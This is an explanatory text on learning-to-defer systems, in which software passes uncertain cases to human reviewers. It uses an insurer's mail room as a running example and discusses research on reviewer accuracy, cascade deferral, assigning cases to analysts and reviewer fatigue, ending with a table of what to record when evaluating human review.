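The rate of missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool in their practice and by 2 points among those who had, but this comparison was not tested for significance. The experienced group was also older and included more physicians, so experience with such tools may not explain the difference.

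The unaided cases always came first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison. The clinicians were also answering an online survey, not treating real patients. Still, the result is a good reason not to take $H$ from a test without software. If the deferral notice raised the error rate of the insurer's staff from 15 to 20 percent, the whole-system error rate on the handwritten forms would be 14 percent instead of 11.8.

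### When the reviewer does no better

Measures such as the share of errors caught count a deferral as a success whenever the system would have got the case wrong. But if the reviewer makes the same mistake, the deferral takes up time without preventing the error.

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, study cascades, in which a small model passes some of its cases to a larger one. Let $\eta_1(x)$ and $\eta_2(x)$ be the probabilities that the first and second model are right on case $x$, and $c$ the cost of using the second, in units of one error. The best rule defers when

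$$\eta_2(x) - \eta_1(x) > c.$$

This is Lonkar's rule for a single case, with the second model in place of the reviewer. A confidence threshold uses only an estimate of $\eta_1$. It works as well as the best rule if the second decider is equally accurate on every case, or more generally if $\eta_1$ ranks cases in the same order as $\eta_1 - \eta_2$.

Jitkrittum and colleagues tested a general image classifier that handed some images to a second model. When the second model had trained on every kind of image, handing over images whenever the classifier's confidence fell below a threshold worked about as well as a rule that also used the second model's confidence. When the second model had trained on all the dog pictures but only 2 or 4 percent of the others, the threshold did clearly worse because it also sent this dog specialist pictures of other things. Thresholds also did worse when the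 mix of classes changed between training and testing, and when some training labels were random, since neither model could predict those labels.

Some of the insurer's forms may be hard for staff as well as the software to route. Suppose 50 of the 450 deferred forms are barely legible, and staff misroute 48 of those and 20 of the other 400. Their overall error rate is still about 15 percent. If the software would also have misrouted 48 of the barely legible forms, having staff review them gains nothing, and the insurer should ask the senders for new copies. Without those 50 forms, the software and staff together make 70 errors on 950 forms, or 7.4 percent.

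Different reviewers may also be good at different cases. Alves and colleagues train a model to predict how likely each analyst is to decide a given case correctly, using past cases that were each decided by only one analyst. A second program then assigns a whole batch to maximize the expected number of correct decisions without giving anyone more cases than they can handle. On bank fraud alerts, this reduced the cost of mistakes by 8.4 percent on average compared with other methods. The nine analysts were simulated, and the software and each analyst received roughly a tenth of the alerts, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works during an overload.

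### Reviewers who tire

A reviewer's accuracy can change within hours. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly called healthy, was 82.7 percent in the early morning and 71.7 percent in the late morning.

Mou and colleagues built a deferral rule that uses a case's position in the work session and whether the expert was right on recent deferred cases. They tested it on small photographs with simulated experts whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real annotators. The combined accuracy of software and expert was 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points higher than with a rule that didn't account for time. Replaying the annotators' actual answers gave similar gains, though the smallest could have been due to chance. Most of the benefit came from learning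 how the expert's accuracy usually changes over a session, since removing the feedback on recent answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points.

When the expert's accuracy fell, this rule let the software keep more cases. An insurer with an error budget has less freedom to do that, but could schedule breaks or have a second person check the late decisions. Mou and colleagues note that a system that rarely defers can't detect when the expert has recovered.

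A shift in the mail probably tires staff more, because they then have more forms to read, and harder ones. Their error rate on 50 forms on a quiet morning may therefore be lower than their error rate on the day when the insurer needs to know it.

### What to record about reviewers

Lonkar lists the figures that an evaluation of human review should report at a minimum, including review time, corrections and unresolved cases. Together with the findings on clinicians and tired experts, they suggest this record for the mail room:

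| What to record | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Error rate on deferred cases | Compare staff decisions with independent labels, separately for each document type and each kind of mistake |
| Wrong proposals accepted, correct ones changed | If staff see the software's proposal, count both |
| Effect of the deferral notice | Give similar forms to staff with and without the notice, choosing at random who sees it |
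| Agreement between reviewers | Have two people decide some forms without seeing each other's answers |
| Unresolved cases | Count the forms that staff pass on or return to the sender |
| Time and workload | Note the minutes per form, the hour of the shift and the length of the queue |
| Experience | Note how long each person has worked with the software |

The independent labels should come from people who didn't review the forms during the test. The report should also give each reviewer's results under a code, because 450 decisions by three people are weak evidence about the rest of the department. Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use such records to monitor individual workers, and they recommend restricting them to deferral decisions.

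The tester should run the review twice, once at the usual 600 documents a day and once at the full 1,000, with forms from the stress set in both runs. If staff make clearly more mistakes in the second run, real capacity is below 1,000, and the insurer should lower $B$ before looking for a threshold.
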